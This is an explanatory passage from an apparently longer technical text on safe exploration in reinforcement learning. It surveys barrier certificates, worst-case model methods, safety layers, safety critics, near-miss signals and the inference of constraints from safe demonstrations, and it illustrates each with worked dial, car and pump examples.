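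A learned function can describe a safe region without listing its states. Luo and Ma took this approach in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), with an algorithm called CRABS. A barrier certificate is a function that is negative at every unsafe state and non-negative at the starting states. From any state where it is non-negative, the policy must lead only to other such states, so the system can't enter the unsafe region. CRABS starts with a safe policy that gets almost no reward, and trains the certificate, a model of the dynamics and a better policy together. To test the certificate, it searches for states where the function is non-negative but the policy leads to a state where it is negative.

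The safety argument assumes that the learned model's error estimates are correct and that the certificate meets its conditions. In simulations with two to four state variables, CRABS had no violations during training, while earlier methods had hundreds before reaching decent rewards. Other methods train a failure predictor on recorded data, so they depend on how well those data cover dangerous situations.

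### Safe under every plausible model

Suppose the driver on ice knows that the brakes slow the car by between 1 and 2 metres per second every second, with a best guess of 1.5. At 10 metres per second, the best guess gives a stopping distance of 33 metres, so braking 35 metres before the barrier looks safe. If the true figure is 1.2, the car needs 42 metres and hits the barrier. Braking 50 metres before the barrier is safe for every figure in the range.

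As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, apply this principle to systems with continuous states and actions. Their algorithm, ActSafe, learns a model that predicts the next state from the present state and action, with a mean and an uncertainty for each prediction. A *plausible model* is any function whose predictions all lie within a set number of standard deviations of the mean. The learner may use a policy π if

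max over all plausible models f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d,

where J_c is the expected total cost over an episode and d is the budget. If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, the true expected cost can't be higher than this maximum. A model that keeps the true dynamics within its stated uncertainty is called *calibrated*. To prove calibration, As and colleagues assume Gaussian noise and a known norm bound on the dynamics, the same kind of assumption that caused trouble for SafeOpt. The learner also needs at least one safe policy to start with.

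ActSafe ignores the reward for a fixed number of episodes at the start. In each one, it runs the safe policy predicted to pass through the most uncertain situations. The data narrow the set of plausible models, which lowers the worst-case cost of other policies and allows ActSafe to run some of them. After these episodes, it starts to maximise reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that the final policy is nearly as good as the best one the learner could safely reach. The required number of episodes can be very large. With everything else fixed, doubling the episode length multiplies one side of the condition that determines this number by 64. They acknowledge that the exact algorithm is hard to implement, and their practical version only approximates the search for the worst plausible model.

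ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of exploration on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole. A version that used only the mean prediction incurred safety costs but reached a higher reward.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues trained a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions differed. These networks start with random weights and contain no information about danger, so the learner first collected data for 200,000 steps without any safety requirement. After that, it broke the constraint much less than the competing methods. The results therefore don't show learning without violations from the first step, and a machine that can't survive the initial data collection would need data from another source, such as a simulator.

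Searching for the worst model in an infinite set is usually impractical. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead draws a finite number of models at random and requires a policy to be safe under all of them. The driver might draw braking figures of 1.1, 1.4 and 1.9. The worst of these, 1.1, requires 45 metres, but the true figure could be 1.0, so the driver should add about 5 metres. The algorithm similarly lowers the cost budget. If it draws enough models, at least one is within a small distance ζ of the truth with probability 1 − δ, and the lower budget covers the remaining difference. As data come in, the algorithm clips every sampled model to the range that is still plausible.

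The theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − 2δ that the expected cost meets the original budget in every episode. But the number of models it needs is about

ln(1/δ) · exp(n · (B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where n is the number of state variables, B is the norm bound, and φ grows as ζ gets smaller. With δ = 0.05, n = 2, B = 2 and φ = 3, this comes to about 66,000 models. With B = 4, it is 11 billion. The paper reports that far fewer are enough in practice, but a learner that uses fewer loses the guarantee.

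The method also maximises reward from the start, without a separate exploration phase, but requires each policy to collect a minimum amount of information. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the requirement changes nothing. When no safe policy can meet it, the learner has little left to find out and stops exploring.

On the simulated pendulum and cart with a pole, the method stayed within the cost budget in every episode, while a version that checked only the mean prediction exceeded it on both tasks. The team then used neural networks to train a real remote-controlled race car, starting from recorded drives. The car had to get round an obstacle made of tyres, and the cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions. The car improved on its starting policy and kept to the safety constraint in all three training runs. This result is empirical, and a budget for collision energy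 may still allow the car to touch a tyre.

ActSafe and the sampling method account for lasting consequences by counting all the costs in an episode, which works only if the episode is long enough. A car that starts to slide in the last second incurs no cost if someone resets it before it reaches the barrier. Yang and colleagues prevent this by requiring the learner to stay safe forever and not letting it end a run just before a violation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the manual resets it relies on are hard to implement in practice.

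### Handing over to a cautious policy

A learner can try a policy that isn't certified as a whole if a safe policy can take over in time. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes this action and the cautious policy chooses all later ones. If the sum is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy acts.

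Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner has used 4. An action with an estimated future cost of 5 is acceptable, because the total would be 9. An action with an estimated future cost of 7 would bring the total to 11, so the cautious policy takes over. That policy is still expected to stay within the budget, because the check before the previous action allowed for a handover at this point.

SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty to the predicted cost wherever its model is uncertain, so it doesn't have to search for the worst model. It trains the new policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from that point on, so it learns to avoid a handover when it can earn more by safely continuing on its own. As the model improves,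 the penalties shrink and the cautious policy steps in less often.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, if the model is calibrated, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They also bound the regret over all of training, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the performance of the final policy. Their expected cost is discounted, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 500 steps ahead counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. They list two open problems, learning without resets and guarantees for individual states.

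The experiments used groups of neural networks to estimate uncertainty, so the calibration of those estimates was an assumption. SOOPER met the constraint throughout training on five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong dynamics. On a real race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five training runs and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

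### Zero violation with several objectives

A delivery robot may have to be fast and save energy. If its designer treats safety as a third objective, a strong preference for speed can outweigh it. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* therefore keeps safety as a constraint and looks for *safe Pareto optimal* policies. A policy is safe Pareto optimal if no other safe policy is better on one objective and at least as good on all the others.

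Removing the unsafe policies from an ordinary list of best trade-offs doesn't produce this set. Suppose the only safe policy scores 5 for speed and 5 for economy, and the only unsafe one scores 6 for both. The ordinary list contains only the unsafe policy, so removing it leaves nothing.

The paper's algorithm needs to know how well a safe policy could do on each objective alone. With m objectives, it therefore runs m + 1 policies in every episode, one for each objective and one for the chosen trade-off, and all of them have to be safe. It counts the transitions it has seen and works out the highest expected cost, C, that a new policy could have under any transition probabilities that fit the counts. If C is above the threshold τ, the learner runs a known safe policy with probability

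(C − τ) / (C − γ),

where γ is now the known cost of the safe policy. With several constraints, it uses the largest of these probabilities.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of these policies violates the constraint. A second algorithm explores only once, with the same guarantee, and can then compute a safe policy for any preference between the objectives. Both algorithms assume a finite number of states and a known, strictly safe policy.

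As with the mixed policy on the dial, the guarantee covers only the expected cost averaged over the random choice of policy. For example, if τ is 10, the safe policy has an expected cost of 4, and the new policy's expected cost could be as high as 16, then the learner picks each with probability one half. The robot therefore follows the new policy in about half of the episodes, and its expected cost in those episodes may exceed τ.

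## Near misses and proxy costs as warning signals

The methods described so far need either a number to learn from, such as a margin or a cost, or a reliable list of what each action can lead to. Often the only clearly defined event is the failure itself, such as a robot falling or a car hitting a barrier. A learner that must avoid every failure needs an earlier signal.

Suppose the dial has a warning lamp that lights whenever the margin is below 1, and the learner knows this and also knows that L = 2. At setting 0 the lamp is off, so the margin is at least 1 and every setting up to 0.5 is safe. The lamp is also off at 0.5, so every setting up to 1 is safe. The learner continues in steps of 0.5 until the lamp first lights at 5.5, then stops there, half a unit short of the limit and without a violation.

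An inspector who answered only "safe" or "unsafe" left the same learner stuck at 0. The lamp is also a yes/no signal, but it marks a line inside the limit, so the learner can see both answers without breaking the constraint. A run with the lamp off shows only that the margin is at least 1, while the near miss at 5.5 shows that it is below 1 there. This doesn't prove that the limit is at 6, because the margin could level off, but it is evidence about the limit obtained without crossing it.

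The designer has to choose the margin at which such an alarm goes off. A lamp that lit only below a margin of 0.1 would let the learner reach 5.95, but in steps of 0.05, so the learner would need 119 steps instead of 11. A graded signal, such as a distance, a force or a temperature, avoids this choice because it shows how fast the danger is growing. An aborted run, in which a person or a program steps in before anything goes wrong, is harder to interpret because, as with GoSafe's interrupted trials, nobody finds out whether the run would have failed. All these signals help only if they track the real danger, and a later section examines whether they do.

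### Correcting an action with a linear model

In a data centre, sensors already measure the quantities that must stay within limits. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use such a graded signal to correct actions before the learner takes them. Let c be a temperature that must not exceed C. From logged data, they train a small neural network to predict how c will change over one time step:

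c(next) ≈ c(now) + v(s) · a.

Here a is the list of control values, and v(s) is the network's estimate of how strongly each control affects the temperature in state s. Because the prediction is linear in a, the nearest action that the model predicts to be safe has a simple formula:

a\* = a − λ · v(s), with λ = max(0, (c(now) + v(s) · a − C) / (v(s) · v(s))).

Suppose the temperature is 24 °C and the limit is 26 °C. One control slows the fans and another cuts the flow of cooling water, with v(s) = (2, 1). The policy outputs a = (1, 1), which would raise the temperature to 24 + 2 + 1 = 27 °C. Then λ is 1/5 = 0.2, and the corrected action is (0.6, 0.8), with a predicted temperature of 26 °C. The fan control changes twice as much as the water control because it has twice the effect. If the original action is already safe, λ is 0 and the action doesn't change.

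This *safety layer* assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. If C is the true limit, the layer leaves no room for momentum or prediction errors, so Dalal and colleagues set C inside that limit. In one simulated task, a ball had to stay between 0 and 1, and the layer started correcting the ball's motion when the ball went below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Training the layer required data whose collection risked violations. For each of four simulated tasks, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, each ending at a time limit or a violation, so the model may have used up to 1,000 real failures per task. They then ran reinforcement learning with the layer ten times on each task, and none of the evaluation episodes during training ended in a violation. They also tried removing the layer and penalising the learner for coming too close to the boundary, but a significant share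 of episodes still ended in violations at all six penalty-zone widths they tested. The distance signal worked much better as a limit on each action than as a penalty to learn from.

On a real plant, the data could come from aborted runs instead. Dalal and colleagues describe systems in which a cautious backup controller takes over when the temperature reaches a conservative cap. But the data have to include varied actions. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed for a whole episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer became worse. Logs of steady, careful operation may therefore be poor data for building the safety layer.

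A one-step prediction would also come too late for the car on ice. Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to systems where, given some slack, changing the action in one or a few steps is enough to avoid a violation.

### Counting the ways out

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) uses a signal that does look ahead. It measures the safety of a state by how many actions in it still allow the learner to avoid failure forever. When the cart from the previous section is travelling at speed 4, three of the five possible speed changes are safe at position 10, two at position 12, one at position 14 and none at position 15. A cart at position 14 hasn't violated the constraint, but only one speed change is still safe, so this state is a near miss.

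The learner can't observe this count directly, only where each action leads and whether it has failed. When an action leads to failure, the learner records 0 for that state and action. Otherwise it records its current estimate of the count for the state it has reached. The zeros gradually spread backwards from the failures to the states that lead to them. A Gaussian process extends the estimates to similar states and actions, so the learner can often infer the border from the shrinking count without crossing it.

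The method still needs some true failures. In a simulation of a spaceship hovering against gravity, its estimate was close to the truth after 250 samples, about 20 (8%) of them failures. A simulated runner on a springy leg needed 500 samples and failed at the same rate, about 40 times. For the runner, the method found most of the border with few or no failures, but needed many more along one edge where the measure drops abruptly, violating the smoothness assumption. Heim and colleagues give no safety guarantee before the estimate has converged, and recommend the method for robots whose failures are costly but not critical.

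A learner may not need to know the whole border. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider a system that already has a controller, where the learner only has to replace unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones. Suppose the controller always selects setting 7 on the dial, which is unsafe, and the nearest safe setting is 6. The unsafe settings within 1 of 7, which are those above 6 and up to 8, form the *critical set*. If the learner mistakes 6.5 for safe, it will use 6.5 and violate the constraint. Mistaking 9 for safe does no harm, because 6 is closer to 7.

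Massiani and colleagues prove that if an estimate of the safe actions includes the nearest safe ones, it leads to the same behaviour as perfect knowledge exactly when it excludes the whole critical set. Including the nearest safe actions matters because a learner that allowed only the settings from 0 to 4, and 9 by mistake, would choose 9.

They tested the idea on a similar hovering spaceship. Starting from a cautious estimate, the learner collected 196 samples in 20 episodes. It failed four times, the last in episode 15. Its final actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2% of the control range on average, even though its estimate left out 43% of the safe combinations of state and action. When the controller instead chose its actions at random, every unsafe action was critical and the learner had to map the whole border.

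This reduces the number of samples needed for learning but does not prevent violations. The learner follows the controller wherever its own estimate permits, and keeps trying actions from the critical set until it has learned from failures to exclude them. If the controller is also still learning, the critical set changes, and Massiani and colleagues leave open how many samples the learner would then need.

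### Predicting failure from earlier failures

A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates the probability of a future failure after a given action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one to satisfy

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The learner rejects any action whose value is above a threshold ε. If it finds no acceptable action, it takes the one with the lowest value.

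Discounting gives distant failures little weight, as it does with SOOPER's cost. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to certain failure 29 steps later has a value of 0.047, below a threshold of 0.05. If the agent can avoid the failure only by acting now, the critic's warning will come too late.

Without any failures in its data, the critic would learn to predict 0 everywhere. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore start with a pre-training phase in which failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator or with a slow-moving robot. In this phase, the learner favours actions just below the threshold to explore the border, and it can fail any number of times.

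The critic reduced later failures but did not eliminate them. While adapting to a new task, the learner fell into a hazard about 1% of the time in a simulated navigation problem. A simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk faster fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε, but the proof assumes that the critic is exact and that its pre-training data cover every state and action the learner will meet later. They do not make these assumptions in the experiments.

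A critic that trains mainly on recent data can forget how to recognize unsafe states, as can a learner that no longer receives penalties. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, keep unsafe samples in a separate store and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. Their critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will fall within a set number of steps. They label every state within that many steps before a fall as unsafe, giving less weight to earlier ones. A period of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall and provides about 25 warning examples per fall. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which could lower the success rate. All the falls in its training data happened in simulation.

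Ju and colleagues correct the robot's actions with a formula similar to Dalal's. They train several critics and reduce the correction when the critics' predictions differ. This avoids large changes based on a doubtful prediction, but it removes less of the predicted danger where the predictions are least reliable. They partly offset this by giving more weight to the critics that predict the most danger. In tests with shoves and uneven ground, their robot fell less often than one with a standard one-step safety filter.

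A critic that ranks states well by risk can still miss many of the dangerous ones. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), the tenth of states with the highest predicted risk had 6.88 times the overall rate of collision within the next two seconds. That tenth therefore contained about 69% of the states that preceded a collision, and the other 31% had lower predicted risk. This is accurate enough for choosing what a robot should practise, which was the paper's purpose, but a safety filter that responded only to that tenth could act too late or not at all.

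### When collisions are too rare

Collision labels alone can produce a poor warning signal. *SIGN* (2025), a drone navigation method, includes a network that predicts collisions. When the network trained only on yes/no labels, its predicted probability did not rise smoothly as the drone approached an obstacle. Adding graded labels based on measured distance made the predictions change gradually from safe to dangerous.

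*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) measures how much a distance signal can speed up learning. With a distance-based term in the reward, all 30 training runs reached a collision rate of zero and stayed there, after a median of 15,000 steps. Without it, only 21 of 30 runs did so within 150,000 steps, with a median of 120,000. But the distance term did not guarantee safety during training, and the final policies reached their goal in 93.5% of attempts with it, compared with 99.0% without it.

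A cost based only on distance can penalise a vehicle for passing close to an obstacle, even when the vehicle is fully under control. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) instead uses a cost that is zero within a learned set of safe motion states and rises only when the vehicle leaves that set. This lets a car on a slippery road make sharp manoeuvres without a penalty, but the cost gives no warning until the car has left the set.

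*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses closeness to other vehicles as a proxy cost because collisions are too rare in short simulations to show whether safety is changing. Before each action, a program called CPSS divides the remaining cost budget by the number of remaining steps to get a limit for that action. If the car has used 4 of a budget of 10 and has 20 steps left, the limit is 0.3. CPSS lowers the limit further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the proposed action would exceed the limit, CPSS replaces it with a safer one.

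Across four simulated driving tasks, CPSS reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069, but in a merging task with the most variable traffic, the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198. Tomashevskiy's theorem covers the proxy cost, not collisions, so the remaining collisions don't contradict it. CPSS acts on a driving policy that was already trained without it, so these rates exclude any collisions during that training.

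In 15 of the 16 combinations of task and traffic, the car's minimum distance was smaller with CPSS, although its proximity risk was much lower. Tomashevskiy's explanation is that CPSS intervenes selectively and doesn't force the car to keep large gaps. A designer who had recorded only the minimum distance would have concluded that CPSS made driving more dangerous.

### Aborting before a failure

A learner can avoid collecting any failures if a simulator can show which actions the learner could undo. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) describes one such method, SAVMPC. Before the learner acts, a simulator predicts the next state, and a planner searches for a way back from there to the present state. If the planner finds one, the learner takes the action. Otherwise the policy proposes another action, and the learner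 aborts the run after a set number of rejections.

The argument for safety assumes that the system can never leave an unsafe state, so any state with a way back to a safe state must itself be safe. A learner that starts in a safe state can therefore check for a way back at every step, without anyone having to define the constraint.

Pflueger and Everett tested SAVMPC on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to balance a pole and earned more reward when the pole leaned close to its limit. In the other, a vehicle had to reach a goal on the far side of a sinkhole. The table shows the final reward and the share of training episodes with a violation.

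| Training method | Pole: violations | Pole: reward | Sinkhole: violations | Sinkhole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 77.3% | 542 | 4.6% | 959 |
| Learned estimate of whether an action is reversible | 35.1% | 539 | 4.0% | 968 |
| Learned policy for returning to the start | 58.5% | 120 | 6.1% | 376 |
| Filter that knows the true constraint | 0 | 538 | 0 | 782 |
| SAVMPC | 0 | 534 | 0 | 843 |

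The two methods that had to learn what they could undo made mistakes while they were learning. SAVMPC could check from the first step.

In a separate test with 300,000 short random runs among obstacles, SAVMPC made no false-safe errors. It made 264,064 false-unsafe errors when the planner had to return to within 0.075 of the earlier state, and 27,974 when the tolerance was 0.15. The looser tolerance loses less performance but weakens the safety argument, because a state close to a safe one is not necessarily safe.

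SAVMPC needs no true failures outside the simulator, but the simulator must represent them correctly. In the dial example, the learner can always turn back from 7 to 3, so the check would accept 7 unless the simulator showed that turning the dial back can't repair the damage to the machine. If the simulator is that accurate, the designer could also do the training in it, as Yang and colleagues point out.

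Human drivers also abort runs when they take over from an automated driving system. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 11,162 takeovers from real vehicles in three Chinese cities, so its method does not depend on crashes for training data. A system that only imitates these drivers can learn to react late, because drivers often step in only after the car has started to go wrong. It may also learn to avoid reasonable manoeuvres that a driver interrupted unnecessarily.

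Ren and colleagues therefore treat the six seconds before each takeover as a warning period. They generate alternatives to the recorded path by starting the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the system's own plans. A scoring network, trained on normal driving and on the takeovers, then picks the best alternative. That alternative replaces the recorded path as the training example only if its score is clearly higher, which happened in about 34% of cases. Replacing 78% of the paths gave worse results.

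In simulations of 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real takeovers, the retrained system succeeded in 81.6%, compared with 70.9% for the original system and 75.3% for one that imitated the drivers directly. It still failed in about 108 scenes.

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses automatic triggers, such as an imminent collision, to hand control to an expert program, which avoids the delay of a human driver. It also collects data from the moments before each takeover and adds more urgent descriptions of what the car should do, so that the system learns to respond earlier. The expert program generates these descriptions, so the warnings depend on how well its triggers and rules describe the danger.

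## Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

People have often run a machine safely for years before anyone tries to automate it, so a learner can study their records before taking its first action. Suppose an operator ran the whole-number dial for 100 rounds and always chose 5, although higher settings give more reward. The records contain only the operator's choices, with no margin readings, warnings or violations.

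Suppose an operator always chooses setting 5, although higher settings would earn more money. A learner can look for the constraint that best explains this choice, such as a limit just above 5, which gives a best guess about what is forbidden. It can also build a certified set, which contains only the settings that the records prove safe. If the operator never broke the constraint, setting 5 is safe, but without further assumptions nothing follows about any other setting.

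### The constraint that best explains the choices

Suppose two equally good routes lead to a warehouse door, and an expert takes the left one three times in a row. If both routes are allowed, the expert takes each with probability 1/2, so this sequence of choices has probability 1/8. If the right route is forbidden, the sequence has probability 1, which makes it eight times as likely.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this comparison into a general method. They assume that experts prefer better routes but sometimes take worse ones. In this *maximum-entropy* model, a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) has the probability

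P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted routes. A constraint C removes routes from this sum. The probability of N independent demonstrations is then

exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N,

or 0 if any of them uses a forbidden route. Only Z depends on the constraint. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the routes an unconstrained expert would most probably have taken, without removing any that the expert did take.

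The evidence for a constraint is stronger when the unused route was more attractive. If the right route earns 1 more than the left, an unconstrained expert would choose left three times with probability 0.02, so the constraint makes those choices about 51 times as likely. If the right route earns 3 less, that probability is already 0.86, and the constraint raises it only slightly. Demonstrations therefore contain little information about dangers that the expert had no reason to approach.

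Without some restriction, the method has a useless solution, which is to forbid everything that doesn't appear in the record. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by building the constraint from small pieces, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the surroundings. Their greedy algorithm repeats three steps:

1. For each piece, calculate what share of the routes predicted under the present constraint would run into it.
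2. Ignore the pieces that any demonstration runs into, and pick the remaining piece with the largest share.
3. Forbid that piece if doing so brings the predicted routes closer to the demonstrated ones by more than a threshold. Otherwise stop.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. After two steps, the algorithm has removed at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of pieces could remove, and the guarantee is at least 63% for any number of steps.

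On the dial, let R(x) = x. An unconstrained operator would choose 10 in 63% of rounds, so the algorithm forbids 10 first, then 9, 8, 7 and 6. The model then predicts 4 in 23% of rounds, but the operator never chose 4 either. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments, the algorithm also forbids 4 and 3 before it stops, leaving 0, 1, 2 and 5. It makes false-unsafe errors at 3, 4 and 6, but a learner that uses its result earns 5 per round and never violates the constraint.

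Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9 by 9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found forbidden states, actions and features, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any route to the goal would include that move. This omission is harmless to a learner with the same goal, but one that has to reach the opposite corner could break the ban immediately.

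They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. To estimate what the walkers wanted, they used earlier recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but marked only some of the blocked squares and wrongly marked three free ones. A lower threshold could have found more blocked squares at the risk of more false alarms.

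The method needs demonstrations without any violations. If an expert crosses a forbidden square even once, the algorithm can never identify that square as forbidden, however often other experts avoid it.

### Learning the constraint in a loop

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm checks states and actions one at a time and needs a model of how the environment responds. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to robots with continuous movements. They train a neural network ζ(s, a) whose output is close to 1 if action a is permitted in state s and close to 0 if it is forbidden. The training alternates between a policy and the network:

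1. Train a policy in a simulator to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding whatever the network currently forbids.
2. Compare the policy's runs with the expert's. Raise ζ for the expert's states and actions and lower it for the policy's.
3. Return to the first step with the updated network.

Where the policy and the expert behave alike, the two adjustments tend to cancel. An extra term in the objective keeps ζ close to 1 unless there is a reason to lower it, so the network forbids as little as possible.

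Anwar and colleagues illustrate the loop with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but in the real world a lion sits on it, so the expert always takes the upper one. The simulator has no lion, so the first policy takes the lower bridge. The network then learns to forbid that bridge because the expert never crosses it.

This training depends on violations, because the network learns that a place is forbidden by comparing policies that went there with an expert who did not. The first policy has no useful information about the constraint, so on the dial it would go straight to 10. The violations are harmless only because they happen in a simulator. Running the same loop on the real machine would damage it in the first round.

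The simulator has to reproduce how the robot moves, but it doesn't have to include the hazards. This is an advantage over SAVMPC, which looks for a way back before each action and needs a simulator that shows which damage is irreversible. Engineers can often model how a machine moves more easily than they can model everything that might harm it. For plants where engineers can't build even this simulator, Anwar and colleagues propose learning constraints from logs alone, which they leave to future work.

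They tested the loop on two simulated robots, with 18 and 113 state variables. Both robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, but the hidden constraint forbade them to go more than 3 units back. The learned policies matched the expert's reward, and a variant of a standard imitation method did equally well.

The two methods gave different results when the team applied the learned constraints to two other robots, a point-like robot that had to move in a circle and the larger robot with two of its legs disabled. With the constraint from the loop, both robots reached expert-level reward. With the constraint from the imitation method, they had no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint, probably because that constraint forbade too much.

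### Different constraints fit the same behaviour

Even perfect demonstrations rarely identify a single constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an expert who takes a detour on a small grid. Three different sets of forbidden squares are consistent with the path. Forbidden squares in the middle explain the detour, but also forbidding squares along the top or bottom edge wouldn't change it, so the expert's behaviour can't show whether those squares are forbidden.

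Most methods choose the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrated behaviour. This is a sensible way to explain behaviour, but it permits any action that the demonstrations give no reason to forbid. The chosen constraint can therefore fit every demonstration and still permit a violation. A certified set instead excludes an action until the learner can show that it is safe.

One response is to track the uncertainty. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over how permissible each action is in each state. An estimate of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is balanced or that there is hardly any, and the width of the distribution distinguishes the two cases. A cautious learner can use this information, but the true constraint may still have a low probability under the learned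 distribution.

The inferred constraint also depends on what the expert wanted. Many combinations of a reward and a constraint can produce the same behaviour, so these methods usually assume that the learner knows the expert's reward. This assumption matters a great deal in the dial example. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that the operator also paid for electricity, so that setting x was worth 10x − x² to the operator. This function peaks at 5, so the operator would have had little reason to go to 10 even without a limit.

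With the same 100 records and the same threshold, the greedy algorithm now forbids only settings 4 and 6. It allows 7, 8, 9 and 10 because an operator with the assumed reward would almost never choose them, even if they were allowed. A learner that earns x per round then chooses setting 10, where the margin is −4. The records contained no violations, and the only mistake was in the assumed reward.

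The survey by Liu and colleagues also covers methods that infer the reward and the constraint together. Only six of the 18 entries in its main table are for demonstrations that cover just part of the environment. Real records usually have this limitation, particularly when they come from careful people who avoid unusual situations.

These methods are all difficult to test on real human behaviour because nobody knows exactly which constraints people obey. Liu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark by adding known constraints to environments and training artificial experts to respect them. Researchers can then count violations, but the artificial experts may be more consistent than real people.

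### Why a learned reward is not a substitute

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, infers a reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. A designer could use it to learn a penalty for dangerous places instead of a constraint. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes an example of how this can fail. A route through a forbidden place earns a reward of 10 and a safe detour earns 9, but the expert always takes the detour. A penalty of 1.5 explains this choice because it lowers the forbidden route's reward to 8.5.

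Now suppose the detour earns only 8. The learner with the penalty takes the forbidden route, which earns 8.5 after the penalty. A learner that had inferred a constraint would still take the detour. From the demonstrations, the learner could infer only that the penalty had to be greater than 1, not how large it needed to be for later tasks.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that inverse reinforcement learning can yield unsafe policies even when the task stays the same. Its counterexample has two actions, each of which the policy may choose with a probability of at most one half, like two pumps that would overheat if either did more than half of the work. The only safe policy chooses between the actions at random with equal probability.

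That policy is optimal only if the learned reward is the same for both pumps, since otherwise the expert would do better by always using the more rewarding one. But if the rewards are equal, always using the first pump is also optimal, so a learner that maximises this reward may do that and break the constraint.

The penalty approach can fail even when the expert's rewards are known. Suppose both pumps earn the same in one task, the second pump earns 1 more in another, and the expert must choose each pump equally often in both tasks. The penalty would have to be equal for both pumps to explain the first task but 1 higher for the second pump to explain the other, so no single penalty explains both tasks.

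### What the demonstrations prove

Lindner and colleagues propose CoCoRL, a method that infers constraints from safe demonstrations without being given the experts' goals. It assumes that several experts pursued different goals under the same constraints, as drivers do when they turn left or right at a junction but obey the same traffic rules. The experts must act safely, but they don't have to be good at their tasks.

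CoCoRL describes each policy π by its *feature expectations* f(π), the average totals of certain measurable quantities over a run, with later steps counting less. For a driver, these might include the time spent above a certain speed and the time spent close behind another car. The method assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights φ and an unknown limit τ. A policy is safe if

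φ · f(π) ≤ τ

for every constraint. From this it follows that the true safe set is *convex*, which means that any mixture of safe policies is also safe. If two policies both have an expected cost of at most τ, a policy whose features are a weighted average of theirs has an expected cost that is the same weighted average, so it can't exceed τ either.

CoCoRL therefore certifies the *convex hull* of the demonstrations' feature expectations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose three safe drivers have feature expectations of (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the first number is the average seconds of fast driving and the second is the average seconds close behind another car. The hull is the triangle with these corners. It contains (1, 1), halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any policy with those feature expectations is safe.

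The point (1.5, 1.5) lies outside the triangle. It would be safe if the rule allowed up to 2 seconds of each behaviour, and unsafe if the rule allowed 2 seconds in total. All three drivers obey both rules, so we can't tell from their records which rule is correct.

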